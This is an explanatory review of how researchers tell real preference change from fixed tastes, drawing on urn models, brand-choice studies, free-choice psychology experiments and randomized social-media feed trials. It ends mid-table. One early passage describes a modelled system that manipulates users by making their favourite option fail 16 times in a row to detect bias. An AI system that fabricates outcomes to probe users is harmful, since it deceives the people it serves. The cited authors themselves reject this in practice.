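Some users are still discovering what they like, so their behaviour changes although their preferences don't. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer from such a person. If the observer assumes only that the person's average regret shrinks towards zero, it can learn to pick a nearly optimal option by copying the person's latest choice. But with only that assumption, every method of estimating how much the person values each option remains unreliable for some learners.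 A penalty on preference change usually needs those values. Abdel Sadek and colleagues find a reliable method for people whose choices settle into the exponential rule used in the recommender simulation, but this again means assuming a choice model.

An AI system could also run tests on its users. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) model a user who chooses repeatedly among several options and learns from the results, but may perceive those results with a bias. Suppose one series is enjoyable 80% of the time and another 40%, but a user registers only half of her good experiences. She will behave exactly like an unbiased user for whom the two series are enjoyable 40% and 20% of the time. No method that uses only her choices can do better than guessing which kind of user she is, and classifiers trained on simulated choices were right 50% of the time.

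The system can detect confirmation bias better if it interferes with the results users get. In this model, the more confident a user is about an option, the more likely she is to disregard a bad result. If the system makes users' favourite option fail repeatedly, unbiased users will give up on it and biased users will keep choosing it. In simulations, 16 forced failures in a row were enough to tell the two apart almost every time. The system learns nothing from this test about the user who registers only half of her good experiences.

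Biechy and colleagues say that 16 consecutive failures would be far too disruptive in practice and that systems should never fabricate outcomes. They recommend tests with consent and low stakes, and they haven't yet tried the method on people. Their model also assumes that the user's tastes stay fixed during the test. Repeated failures might change a real person's tastes as well as her beliefs, so the test could cause the kind of preference change that the objective is supposed to prevent.

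## Habit or fixed taste: what purchase records can and cannot show

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem allows people to be irrational in any way. Economists usually rule this out by assuming that people choose what is best for them. Even with that assumption, records of their choices may not reveal whether their preferences changed.

### Changing behaviour with unchanging tastes

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, propose that economists treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people, and find other explanations for apparent changes of taste. In their main example, the more good music people hear, the more of it they tend to want. Most of us would say that their taste for it has grown. Stigler and Becker suppose instead that people value the appreciation of music, which they produce from time and skill. Listening builds this skill, a form of "consumption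 capital", so each later hour yields more appreciation.

Suppose Bob values a unit of appreciation at 10 and an hour of anything other than music at 15. As a novice he gets one unit from an hour of music, and after ten hours of practice he gets two. An hour of music is therefore worth 10 to him at first and 20 later, although he values appreciation the same throughout. A rival account is that Bob gets the same thing out of every hour of music but has come to like it twice as much. Any given hour is worth the same to him under both accounts, so they predict the same choices.

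Heroin works the other way round. Each dose reduces the user's capacity for euphoria, so he needs more heroin to get the same effect. If he cuts back on euphoria only a little as it becomes more expensive, he uses more heroin but gets less euphoria. Stigler and Becker conclude that a user who foresaw this is still better off than if somebody had prevented him from using heroin. On their account, a system that introduced Bob to heroin would not change his preferences, so a penalty on preference change would be zero.

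They say that their thesis has no direct proof and that economists should judge it by how useful its explanations are. This is a reasonable way to choose a research programme, but a designer can't use it to determine whether Bob's preferences changed.

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, turn the idea into a full model of a person who plans ahead. Enjoyment depends on current consumption, c, and on a stock of past consumption, S, which grows with c and decays at rate δ. The person discounts the future at rate σ. Becker and Murphy call a good potentially addictive for someone if consuming more of it now leads that person to consume more later. In a simple version of the model, this happens when

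(σ + 2δ) · α_cS > −α_SS

Here α_cS measures how much a larger stock adds to the enjoyment of the next unit, and −α_SS measures how quickly further additions to the stock become less beneficial or more harmful. If the two sides are equal, past consumption has no effect on how much the person consumes now, even though it affects how much they enjoy it. If σ is 0.1 and δ is 0.2, the sides are equal when α_cS is 2 and −α_SS is 1. An observer would see purchases that don't depend on the past and conclude, wrongly, that the person's enjoyment doesn't either. An exact balance would be a coincidence, but a partial one would still make enjoyment look less dependent on the past than it is.

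### Two populations with identical records

A mathematical example shows how little the records may reveal. Each new user of a video service has an urn with one red ball, for conspiracy videos, and one black ball, for cookery videos. The user draws a ball at random, watches that kind of video, and puts the ball back with another of the same colour. Statisticians call this a Pólya urn. After one conspiracy video, the chance that the next is also a conspiracy video is 2/3, and after two it is 3/4.

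On a second service, watching videos does not change users. Each user has a fixed probability p of choosing a conspiracy video, and these probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. A user who has chosen one conspiracy video is more likely to have a high p, so the chance that the next choice is also a conspiracy video is again 2/3. After two conspiracy videos, it is again 3/4.

| First three choices | Users with urns | Users with fixed tastes |
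|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy, conspiracy, conspiracy | 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4 | Average of p³ = 1/4 |
| Conspiracy, conspiracy, cookery | 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12 | Average of p²(1 − p) = 1/12 |
| Conspiracy, cookery, conspiracy | 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12 | Average of p²(1 − p) = 1/12 |
| Cookery, conspiracy, conspiracy | 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12 | Average of p²(1 − p) = 1/12 |

The match holds for sequences of every length. On both services, a particular sequence of n choices that includes k conspiracy videos has probability k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!. Researchers therefore can't tell the two services apart from logs of free choices, however many users the logs cover.

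Now suppose each service makes every new user watch a conspiracy video first. The next free choice will be another conspiracy video with probability 2/3 among users with urns, but only 1/2 among users with fixed tastes. After ten conspiracy videos, the probabilities are 11/12 and 1/2. Under the exponential choice rule with β = 1, a probability of 11/12 means the user now values a conspiracy video about 2.4 more than a cookery video, having valued the two equally at the start.

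A correct penalty for influence is therefore positive on the first service and zero on the second. A model trained only on free choices can't be used to determine which penalty is right. If the model treats the ten imposed videos as ten choices, it will forecast 11/12 for both services and penalize the second for an effect it doesn't have.

### Heckman's distinction

Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, calls the two explanations true and spurious state dependence. Under true state dependence, someone who has had an experience will behave differently from an otherwise identical person who hasn't. Spurious state dependence comes from heterogeneity, or lasting differences between people that the researcher can't see. Heckman adds in a note that the symmetric Pólya urn gives the same sequences as a population whose fixed tastes follow a Beta distribution. The even spread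 used above is one such distribution.

The match depends on the same rule applying to both colours. Suppose that only conspiracy videos are habit-forming, so that a user adds a ball after drawing red but not after drawing black. Conspiracy followed by cookery then has probability 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, while cookery followed by conspiracy has probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. In a population with fixed tastes, the two orders are equally common however much tastes vary between users, so in this case a log of free choices would be enough to rule out fixed tastes.

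The order of past choices can also help predict the next choice even when no choice affects later ones. In another of Heckman's urn schemes, somebody replaces a random portion of the balls after every draw, whatever colour was drawn, so recent draws predict the next one better than old draws do. A penalty-based objective should include this kind of preference drift in its baseline.

Heckman applied the distinction to married women's employment. Of 198 women aged 45 to 59, about 80% either worked in all three years from 1968 to 1970 or in none of them. His estimate of the effect of recent work on current employment was 1.46 in a model that ignored unseen differences between the women, 0.136 in his most general model, and 0.273 in the version he preferred. He concluded only tentatively that recent work had any effect on the older women's employment, and he found no evidence of an effect for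 332 women aged 30 to 44.

An estimate of a feed's influence based on the raw persistence of clicks could be too high in the same way. The size of the error depends on how much people differ to begin with, so it may not be tenfold.

True state dependence still doesn't imply a change in preferences, because Heckman's definition also covers changes in prices and in the options people have. In a rough decomposition, he attributed 49% of the effect of work experience to higher wages. The other 51% combined psychological reinforcement, the fixed costs of starting work and other influences that his data couldn't separate. A penalty on preference change should count the effect of reinforcement but not that of higher wages.

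### Do shoppers become loyal to what they happened to buy?

Supermarket purchases are useful for studying state dependence because people repeatedly choose between the same brands. Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2010), in *State dependence and alternative explanations for consumer inertia*, studied why households tend to buy the brand they bought last time. Such studies usually fit a model in which the last brand bought gets some extra value, and use discounts to estimate how much. If a discount persuades a household to try an unfamiliar brand, a household with fixed tastes will go back to its old brand when the price rises again, whereas under state dependence some of the extra demand will remain.

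If a model allows too little variation in taste between households, a household's lasting preference will look like an effect of its last purchase. Dubé and colleagues therefore used a very flexible distribution of tastes. They still found inertia, and they also ruled out as the cause taste shocks that persist from one purchase to the next, which resemble Heckman's drifting urn.

Dubé and colleagues then compared three reasons why a purchase might affect the next one. The first, which they call loyalty, is that buying a brand may make people like it more. People may also stick with a brand because looking at the alternatives takes effort (search), or because they have learned how good it is (learning). The researchers found that the data fitted loyalty but not search or learning. This is closer to evidence of preference change than Heckman's result, although Stigler and Becker could still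 describe loyalty as consumption capital.

Levine and Seiler (2022) later used a cleaner source of variation and got a different answer. In *Identifying State Dependence in Brand Choice*, they studied bottled water purchases around 14 US hurricanes between 2006 and 2017. People stock up before a storm, and shops probably run out of some brands. Levine and Seiler didn't observe empty shelves, but they saw demand jump and more households switch brands. These households should return to their usual brands as soon as they can if their tastes are fixed, but more slowly if their last purchase influences the next.

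Households went back to their earlier brands on the first trip after a storm. Among 1,430 households that bought water before, during and after a storm, 66.1% of brand choices on the last trip before it matched the household's previous purchase. That share fell to 60.0% during the storm. On the first trip afterwards, 68.2% of choices matched what the household had bought before the storm. The rise from 66.1% was not statistically significant, and the 95% confidence interval ruled out a fall of more than 0.5 percentage points.

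Levine and Seiler also fitted the usual kind of model to bottled water purchases, using a different set of households, and did find state dependence. The estimates implied that matching would stay below normal for about four weeks after a storm, an effect far outside the confidence interval of the hurricane test. They suggest that discounts may coincide with advertising or better shelf placement, which can keep affecting sales after the price goes back up. The model's assumptions about the spread of tastes, or about what households bought before the records began, may also have been wrong.

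The hurricane test is convincing evidence against a strong effect of the latest purchase, at least for bottled water. It is much weaker evidence against a habit that builds up slowly, which Levine and Seiler didn't set out to study. Suppose a shopper's choices follow a Pólya urn, and she has bought one brand 14 times out of 20. The chance that she buys it next is 15/22, or 68%. One forced purchase of another brand lowers this to 15/23, or 65%. Since the storms changed only about 6 choices in 100, the average fall would be around 0.2 percentage points, too small for the test to detect.

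### What choices leave open when people plan ahead

The purchase models above mostly estimate what a person wants now. Someone who plans ahead may choose an option for what it leads to, which makes their preferences harder to infer.

Suppose one evening of music gives Bob a skill that will be worth 10 to him on later evenings. As a novice, he chooses music half the time, so under the exponential choice rule, music and the alternative must have the same total value. If Bob ignores the future, he must enjoy the two equally. If he gives the future a weight of 0.5, music tonight must be worth 5 less to him than the alternative, and at a weight of 0.9 it must be worth 9 less. His choices are the same in all three cases, but the difference matters to a system choosing for his last evening on the service, when the skill will be of no further use. Playing music that evening makes him no worse off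 if he ignores the future, but leaves him 9 worse off if his weight is 0.9.

Rust (1994), in *Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes*, gives a general version of this result, in which choices alone can't determine both people's preferences and how heavily they discount the future. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, work out what a researcher has to add. The values of the other options can be recovered once the researcher supplies three things:

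- the distribution of the random influences on each choice
- the discount factor, which is the weight people give to the future
- the value of one reference option, now and in every later condition

The reference option matters most for questions about influence. Economists often set its value to zero in every condition, which is harmless for many purposes. In Bob's original example, doing nothing is worth 10 to him before conversion and −100 afterwards. His choices show only that a conspiracy video is worth 110 less than doing nothing before conversion and 200 more afterwards. If a designer sets the value of doing nothing to zero in both conditions, ten steps of conspiracy content appear to be worth −110 + 9 × 200 = 1,690 more than ten steps of doing nothing, when the true difference is 700.

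A penalty weight of 100 was enough to protect Bob when the designer knew his true values. If the designer uses the values recovered from his choices instead, showing him the content scores 1,690 − 900 = 790 and not showing it scores 0, so the system shows it. The weight would have to exceed about 188 to protect him.

Data can sometimes replace one of the three assumptions. To learn how much people care about the future, a researcher needs something that changes the later consequences of a choice but not its immediate appeal. *Is Addiction "Rational"?* uses cigarette tax increases that American states had enacted but that had not yet taken effect. Consumption fell after the announcements, while the old tax still applied. The paper also finds that earlier evidence for the rational addiction model was very fragile.

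The fall in smoking before a price rise suggests that smokers look ahead, but it doesn't show that their preferences are stable. A smoker who expects each cigarette to strengthen his taste for the next one would also have a reason to cut down early.

### What a log would need to contain

The most direct way to separate influence from fixed taste is to vary exposure at random, which serves the same purpose as the forced first video in the urn example. Levine and Seiler describe the ideal experiment as one that randomly assigns customers to switch products. The simulated logs in Carroll and colleagues' recommender study had this random variation, but an ordinary recommender shows conspiracy videos mainly to people who have already clicked on them, so exposure and taste are correlated in its logs.

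Without randomization, a researcher can look for something that changes people's options but not their tastes, as the hurricanes did. *The Evolution of Brand Preferences* (Bronnenberg, Dubé and Gentzkow, 2010) uses where consumers used to live to isolate the effect of past experience on present purchases. This method covers years of exposure instead of one shopping trip, so it can detect habits that form slowly, although people don't choose where to live at random. On a video service, a researcher could study a series that disappeared because its licence expired, but not one that was removed because viewers were losing interest, since their tastes had already begun to change.

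The researcher also has to know what people did before the data began. *State-Dependent Demand Estimation with Initial Conditions Correction* (Simonov, Dubé and colleagues, 2019) studies the bias that arises in brand-choice models when this information is missing. Heckman faced the same problem and had to estimate how much the women had worked before his data began.

Even in a randomized experiment, the result depends on how many choices users have already made. If a Pólya urn starts with two balls and gains one with each choice, it holds 100 after 98 choices, and one more forced choice changes the probability of a conspiracy video by less than one percentage point. An experiment on long-standing users would therefore show almost no influence of viewing on later choices, even though earlier viewing produced all the differences between those users.

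| What identification needs | Recommender logs | Chatbot logs |
|---|---|---|
| Random variation in exposure | Only where the company has randomized feeds | Some, because chatbots usually generate answers partly at random; more where the company assigns users to different versions at random |
| Changes in options that don't depend on tastes | Sometimes, such as outages or expired licences, if the log records the cause | Sometimes, such as outages or the withdrawal of an old version |
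| Known starting conditions | The first session, if logging began by then, but not what the person watched elsewhere | The first conversation, if the company kept it, but not what the person read or asked elsewhere |

Chatbot logs also usually lack the rejected options that a recommender's log can include, because a chatbot usually gives one answer at a time. A rating shows how the user reacted to that answer, not which of several answers the user would have chosen. Side-by-side comparisons record such a choice, but a single comparison doesn't show whether earlier conversations shaped it. To find that out, the company would have to link each comparison to the user's history and know which parts of that history it had assigned at random.

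## Fifty years of experiments on whether choosing changes liking

A user who picks one of two chatbot answers may come to like that answer more because she picked it. Psychologists have tested this idea since 1956. Their standard experiment would have given much the same result if choosing had no effect on anyone's preferences, but for about fifty years most of them believed it confirmed the idea.

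### The free-choice experiment

In *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives*, Brehm (1956) asked female students to rate eight products, such as a toaster and a portable radio, on a scale from 1 to 8. He then offered each student a choice between two of them as payment, and afterwards she rated all eight again. When the first ratings of the two products were close, the chosen product's rating rose by 0.26 points on average and the rejected product's fell by 0.66. Psychologists call this widening gap the spreading of alternatives.

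Brehm explained it by cognitive dissonance, a theory his adviser Leon Festinger was developing. Once someone has chosen the toaster over the lamp, the lamp's good points conflict with her decision, and she reduces the discomfort by thinking better of the toaster and worse of the lamp. The theory predicts more spreading after a close choice. Among students who read a report on both products before the second rating, the gap grew by 0.79 points after close choices and by 0.11 after easier ones.

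Brehm also checked for other causes. He gave 30 students a product without offering a choice, and their average rating of it did not change, so owning a product was not enough to change its rating. He corrected for regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low ratings to be less extreme the second time. He left out 48 students who chose the product they had rated lower, and reported that leaving them out could not explain his results.

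Later researchers found the same spreading with jobs, smells and art prints, and in people with amnesia.

### How fixed preferences produce the same result

Chen and Risen (2010) point out in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* that a choice reveals something about preferences that a noisy first rating misses. A student who rates the toaster and the lamp equally and then picks the toaster probably already liked it slightly better. Her second rating is likely to reflect that preference even if choosing had no effect on her.

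Suppose each video series is worth either 5 or 7 to Bob, with equal probability, and that value never changes. Each time he rates a series, his rating is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. He has rated a comedy series and a cookery series 6 each, so each could be a 5 rated too high or a 7 rated too low. He then picks the series that is worth more to him, or tosses a coin if they are worth the same. The four cases in the table are equally likely.

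| Value of comedy | Value of cookery | Average second rating of the chosen series | Average second rating of the rejected series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| 7 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Average of the four cases | | 6.5 | 5.5 |

Bob's rating of the chosen series rises by half a point and his rating of the rejected one falls by as much, although his preferences are fixed. Brehm's checks would not detect the problem. Series that Bob first rated 6 still average 6 the second time, so there is no regression to correct. A series given to him at random would also average 6, just as the ratings of Brehm's gifts stayed the same.

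Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated the experiment with 80 items, fixed preferences and random errors in the ratings. Close choices produced clear spreading and easy choices almost none, because a choice adds little information when the first ratings already differ widely. When both items were attractive, most of the spreading came from a fall in the rejected item's rating, as it did among Brehm's students. Dissonance theory predicts the same patterns, so repeatedly confirming them could not show which explanation was right.

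Chen and Risen offered a theorem that spreading must appear whenever ratings and choices both reflect stable preferences and the ratings are imperfect. Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015) show in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* that the theorem is wrong as stated, though it holds in a particular case. The proof assumes that if one item starts out two points ahead, it will on average still be two points ahead in the second rating. Noisy ratings usually regress toward the mean, so the later gap tends to be smaller. This doesn't affect Bob's example, where the first ratings are equal.

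The same oversight affected an experiment in which four-year-olds chose between two of three stickers they liked about equally, and then between the one they had rejected and the third. The researchers expected half the children to pick the rejected sticker if choosing had no effect. Only 37% did, which looked like evidence that rejecting a sticker had made them like it less. Chen and Risen explain the oversight with the example of a child who likes an apple, a banana and a cherry about equally. The child picks the apple over the banana, and then chooses between the banana and the cherry. Three orders of preference put the apple above the banana, and only one of those puts the banana above the cherry. So even with fixed preferences, only about a third of children should pick the banana.

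Chen and Risen then tested their argument on 80 students, who ranked 15 art prints twice. Each student also chose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth. Half chose before the second ranking, and their chosen and rejected prints moved apart by 2.20 places on average. The other half chose after the second ranking, yet the prints they would go on to choose and reject had already moved apart by 1.75 places. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The traditional analysis, which excludes people who chose the lower-ranked print, but only if they were in the first group, would have produced a significant effect from the same data.

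In a second experiment, 100 students knew that they would receive the print they chose. The chosen and rejected prints moved apart by 1.94 places when students made the choice after the first ranking and before the second, and by 0.94 places when they made it after both. This difference was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06).

### What the redesigned tests found

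When the choice comes last, researchers can estimate how much spreading occurs without any effect of choosing and subtract that from the total. In Bob's case, the estimate would be the full point, so the effect of choosing would be zero.

This control can also expose mistaken conclusions about what causes spreading. *Cognitive Dissonance Resolution Is Related to Episodic Memory* (2014) reports more spreading for items that people later remembered correctly as chosen or rejected. The same difference appeared when people chose after both ratings, so it doesn't show that remembering a choice changes preferences. The paper suggests that people pay more attention to some choices, which makes those choices easier to remember and more informative about what they already liked.

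Another solution is to make the choice uninformative. In *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010) told 21 people that two holiday destinations would flash on a screen too briefly to see, and asked them to press a button for the one they preferred. The screen actually showed meaningless symbols. The researchers then told each person which destination they had supposedly picked. Ratings of these destinations rose afterwards, while ratings of the rejected ones did not change. In two further groups, a computer made the choice and neither rating changed. The samples were small and the choices were hypothetical. In a later blind-choice test with 44 people, reported in *Relation between choice-induced preference change and depression*, ratings of chosen and rejected pictures did not change.

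*Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) is the best summary of the corrected experiments. It combines 43 studies with 2,191 participants, all using designs meant to avoid the artifact. The average effect was 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49), and the analysis found no evidence that selective publication explained it. An earlier pooled estimate from traditional experiments was 0.61.

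There is good evidence that choosing can change later ratings, but the traditional experiments exaggerated how much. The effect may also depend on what people choose between. *Does Choice Change Preferences?* (2021) reports a large preregistered experiment on decisions under risk, with real consequences for participants, that found no support for an effect of merely choosing.

### Why the ratings change

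The effect that remains after removing the artifact has several possible explanations. Sharot and colleagues note that their result fits both dissonance theory and self-perception theory, which holds that people learn what they like by observing what they choose. Their participants believed that the button press had revealed a preference they weren't aware of, so they may have updated their opinion of their own tastes. A computer's choice gave them no reason to do so. People can even draw such conclusions from choices they never made. *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* (2020) describes a taste test in which experimenters secretly switched the jams, and participants then justified a choice that wasn't theirs.

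A third possibility is that ratings change while people are deciding. Lee and Pezzulo (2026), in *Choice-induced preference change under a sequential sampling model framework*, describe someone who rates a chocolate bar and an orange equally highly because both taste good. When she has to choose between them, she also considers health and takes the orange. She later rates the orange higher because she now gives more weight to health. This could explain much of the effect in studies that use a choice-last control, since people in the control group don't compare the items until they have finished rating them. It can't explain the blind choices, where participants had no destinations to compare.

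These explanations matter for a penalty on preference change. Dissonance would mean that the choice changed what the person wants, while self-perception might mean that it changed only her beliefs about herself. The woman with the orange has thought more carefully about her decision, which many designers would want to encourage. A half-point rise in a rating looks the same in all three cases.

### Good predictions from the wrong process

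Suppose a video service builds the traditional interpretation into its preference-dynamics model. The model assumes that choosing between two equally rated series adds half a point to the value of the chosen one and takes half a point from the other. For users like Bob, it predicts the average second ratings of 6.5 and 5.5 exactly. Testing it on new users who choose freely would reveal no error, just as free choices could not distinguish the two populations in the urn example.

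The error matters when the service is penalized for the preference shifts the model predicts. The model predicts a total shift of 1 point each time Bob chooses a series for himself, and no shift if the service picks one for him at random. Bob's own pick is worth 6.5 to him on average, and a random one is worth 6. With any penalty weight above one half, the service therefore scores higher by picking at random, even though letting Bob choose would not have changed his preferences.

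A model that attributed all spreading to noisy ratings would make the opposite mistake and miss real effects of choosing. To find out how much spreading comes from noise and how much from choosing, a service would have to run tests like those psychologists eventually ran, such as asking some users to choose only after they had rated everything twice. The simulated recommender study described earlier doesn't help here, because its users' preferences responded to the items on offer, not to the act of picking one.

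### If there is no fixed preference to measure

Bob's example assumes that each series has a definite value to him and that his ratings measure it with some error. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue instead that people construct preferences from reasons and values, such as health or beauty, and sometimes have no settled way of trading one value against another. The word "preference" can mean a disposition to choose something, a liking for it or a considered judgement in its favour. In the free-choice experiment, researchers measure liking by ratings and the disposition to choose by choices, then treat both as signs of a single quantity.

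If Tan and colleagues are right, the woman with the orange may not have ranked the two snacks until she compared them. The designer of a current-preference objective would then have no single initial preference to record. He would record a tie if he asked her to rate each snack separately, and a preference for the orange if he asked her to choose.

Chen and Risen also considered the possibility that rankings measure preferences perfectly but the preferences fluctuate. In that case, someone's first ranking shouldn't help predict her choice once her second ranking is known. They concluded that it did help, but their counts don't support this. Of the 40 students who chose after both rankings, 31 ranked the same print higher both times, and 28 of them chose it. The other nine reversed the order, and eight of them chose the print they now ranked higher. Students followed their latest ranking about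 90% of the time whether or not the first one agreed with it. Forty people are too few to settle the matter, but fluctuating preferences fit these numbers at least as well as fixed ones. The criticism of Brehm's experiment holds either way, because the prints' rankings moved apart before anyone had chosen between them.

For some purposes, it may not matter whether hidden preferences exist. *Does Choice Change Preferences?* points out that predicting future choices from past ones requires only that people's choice patterns, or the mechanism that makes them vary, be stable. A shop can decide how many oranges to order without knowing whether its customers have a fixed ranking of snacks.

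A designer could build a limited safeguard on the same basis. The objective could penalize a predicted rise in how often Bob seeks out conspiracy videos, compared with the baseline policy, instead of a predicted shift in his preferences. This requires a model of what he will do under each policy, which a randomized trial can test directly. But the penalty would apply equally if he sought out more of the videos to write an article debunking them, and it would not measure how bad any increase was for him. Tan and colleagues would judge that by standards for how an assistant ought to behave, agreed by the people it affects, instead of by measuring what each user prefers.

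## Feed experiments: what randomization reveals about preference change

A randomized trial can compare what happens under two policies, but it can't do this for Bob alone, because nobody can observe him both with and without the feed over the same period. Comparing him with himself a month earlier doesn't solve the problem, since his opinions might have changed that month even without the feed.

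Bob would score Y₁ on an opinion survey if he used the feed and Y₀ if he didn't. The feed's effect on him is Y₁ − Y₀, but we can observe only one of the two scores. Random assignment gets around this by comparing groups. If a coin toss decides who gets the feed, the groups differ only by chance at the start, so the difference between their average scores estimates the average of Y₁ − Y₀. The estimate applies to the kind of people in the trial, the period studied and the outcome measured.

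A penalty on preference change usually needs a different quantity, the average distance |Y₁ − Y₀|. Suppose all users start at 50, and without the feed half would drift to 45 and half to 55. If the feed makes each user drift the other way, the treatment and control groups both end up with half their users at 45 and half at 55. The trial shows no effect, even though the feed changed every treated user's final score by 10 points.

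### What three experiments changed

Three recent experiments randomized what people saw and then surveyed their attitudes. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a copy of YouTube's interface and varied how one-sided its recommendations were. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, rearranged people's real feeds on X (formerly Twitter). Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid X users to stay on an assigned feed, either the algorithmic one or the chronological one, which shows the latest posts from accounts they follow.

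| | People | Exposure | What varied | Main measure of attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 8,883 recruited for four experiments | About 23 minutes | In three experiments, whether two or three of every four recommendations took the same side as the last video | Views on gun control or the minimum wage, from 0 to 1 |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 | 7 days | More or fewer hostile political posts | Warmth towards the other party, from 0 to 100 |
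| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 | About 7 weeks | Algorithmic or chronological feed | An index of views on policy and current news |

The one-sided recommendations on the YouTube copy changed what people watched much more than what they thought. Liberals chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often than with balanced recommendations, and conservatives chose them 12 points less often. Picking at random from the one-sided lists would have produced a change of about 12 points, so the change in viewing need not reflect new tastes. A preference-dynamics model that ignored which videos were recommended would still show a shift in preferences.

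Most of the effects on attitudes were indistinguishable from zero, although the experiments could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04. The exceptions, both in the third experiment, were shifts of 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among moderates who had started with a conservative video. In the fourth, Liu and colleagues removed the choice of videos and showed some people an increasingly extreme sequence, which had no more effect than a sequence of constant extremity. Moderates did respond to whether the videos were liberal or conservative, so the survey could detect persuasion.

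A small average effect doesn't rule out large effects on some people. Among conservatives in the first experiment, the confidence interval reached 0.04, which Liu and colleagues translate as 16% of people moving up one level on every five-point question. The same figure could also mean 8% moving up two levels, or a smaller share moving further.

Changing people's X feeds for a week changed how they felt about the opposing party. Piccardi and colleagues used a language model to find political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as partisan animosity or support for undemocratic practices. A browser extension moved these posts down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others. People who saw fewer felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group did (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). People who saw more felt 2.48 degrees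 colder than their control group did (0.17 to 4.79). Northeastern University, where one of the researchers works, reports shifts of about 2 points in each direction for the version that *Science* published in 2025.

Short surveys inside the feed also measured anger on a 100-point scale. Anger fell by about 5 points with fewer hostile posts and rose by about 5 with more. The survey after the trial showed no significant effect on emotions, and Piccardi and colleagues infer that the effects were probably short-lived. But that survey asked about emotions while reading social media over the previous week, so it should have picked up the anger even if it had since faded. Its five-point scale may have been too coarse to detect the change. Moods are part of θ in Carroll and colleagues' formalism, so whether a penalty counts the anger might depend on when and how the designer measures it.

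The trial provides little evidence on whether a recommender would get more engagement by making people more hostile. None of the differences in engagement was statistically significant, but people who saw more hostile posts reposted 1.07% of what they saw, compared with 0.52% in their control group. A larger trial might confirm a difference of that size. An outside expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain warns against generalizing from a heated phase of the 2024 US election and from users whose feeds were already full of politics.

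### When turning a feed off does not undo it

Before Gauthier and colleagues' study, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed and 24% used the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned people in both groups to one feed or the other, so they could measure the effect of turning the algorithm on for chronological users and off for algorithmic users.

Turning the algorithm on made opinions more conservative, raising the index of views on policy and current news by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). For example, 25% of those who switched to the algorithm considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Turning the algorithm off changed the index by only 0.02 standard deviations, also in the conservative direction. That estimate is statistically indistinguishable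 from zero, but it is precise enough to rule out a reversal as large as the original shift.

Part of the explanation may lie in people's feeds rather than in their minds. The algorithm showed users more posts by conservative activists, and some users began following these accounts. After seven weeks, 11.7% of those who had switched to the algorithm followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who had not. A chronological feed consists of posts from followed accounts, so it keeps showing posts from accounts that the algorithm led people to follow. At the end of the trial, conservative accounts supplied roughly 24% of the posts in users' chronological feeds if they had been on the algorithm, compared with 15% if they had not.

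A designer might choose a chronological feed as the baseline policy because it seems neutral. If the designer simulates that feed with the accounts the user follows now, the baseline already includes part of the system's influence, its effect on whom the user follows, and the penalty doesn't count that part. To remove this effect from the baseline, the designer needs to know which accounts the user would have followed without the algorithm, which is another counterfactual that nobody observed.

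The asymmetry also matters if the change is in Bob's mind. In the original example, Bob returns to his old outlook within a step if the system does nothing. Suppose instead that he stays converted, and that the system starts planning after his conversion. If its model wrongly predicts that he will revert, the counterfactual objective still recommends showing one conspiracy video and then stopping. Bob, still converted, then spends nine steps with a service that he values at −100 a step. If the model correctly predicts that he will stay converted, the objective scores every step by his converted preferences, so it recommends constant conspiracy content, which is the lock-in it was supposed to avoid.

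A penalty-based objective has a similar problem. It does not penalize showing Bob more conspiracy content if he would stay converted under the baseline too, unless the baseline starts from his preferences before the conversion, as in the recommender study.

Gauthier and colleagues also measured attitudes towards the parties, and neither switch changed them detectably. Another experiment changed such attitudes within a week by reranking hostile posts, but it targeted one kind of content, while this one switched the whole feed. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that opinions on current issues may change more quickly than deeper political identities. A model that correctly predicts how one of these changes may therefore be wrong about the other.

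### Predicting a trial before running it

A developer could use experiments like these to test a preference-dynamics model:

1. Fit the model to existing data and then stop changing it.
2. Choose a new policy and write down the predicted effect, with a margin of error, for a particular outcome, group of users and date.
3. Assign some users to the new policy at random and the rest to the baseline policy.
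4. Compare the measured effect with the prediction, and with what rival models predicted.

The prediction has to be made before the results are known because a flexible model can be adjusted afterwards to fit almost any result. The policy should be new because a model can do well on data from familiar policies and fail on others, as happened in the recommender simulation. All three research teams registered their plans in advance, which limits the freedom to choose an analysis after seeing the results, but none tested a forecast from a preference-dynamics model.

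The developer also has to pick a trial for which the rival models make different predictions. The table gives simplified predictions for the X experiment from four possible models, in standard deviations, compared with people who stayed on their original feed.

| Model | Turn on for chronological users | Turn off for algorithmic users | Turn on for chronological users, then off again |
|---|---|---|---|
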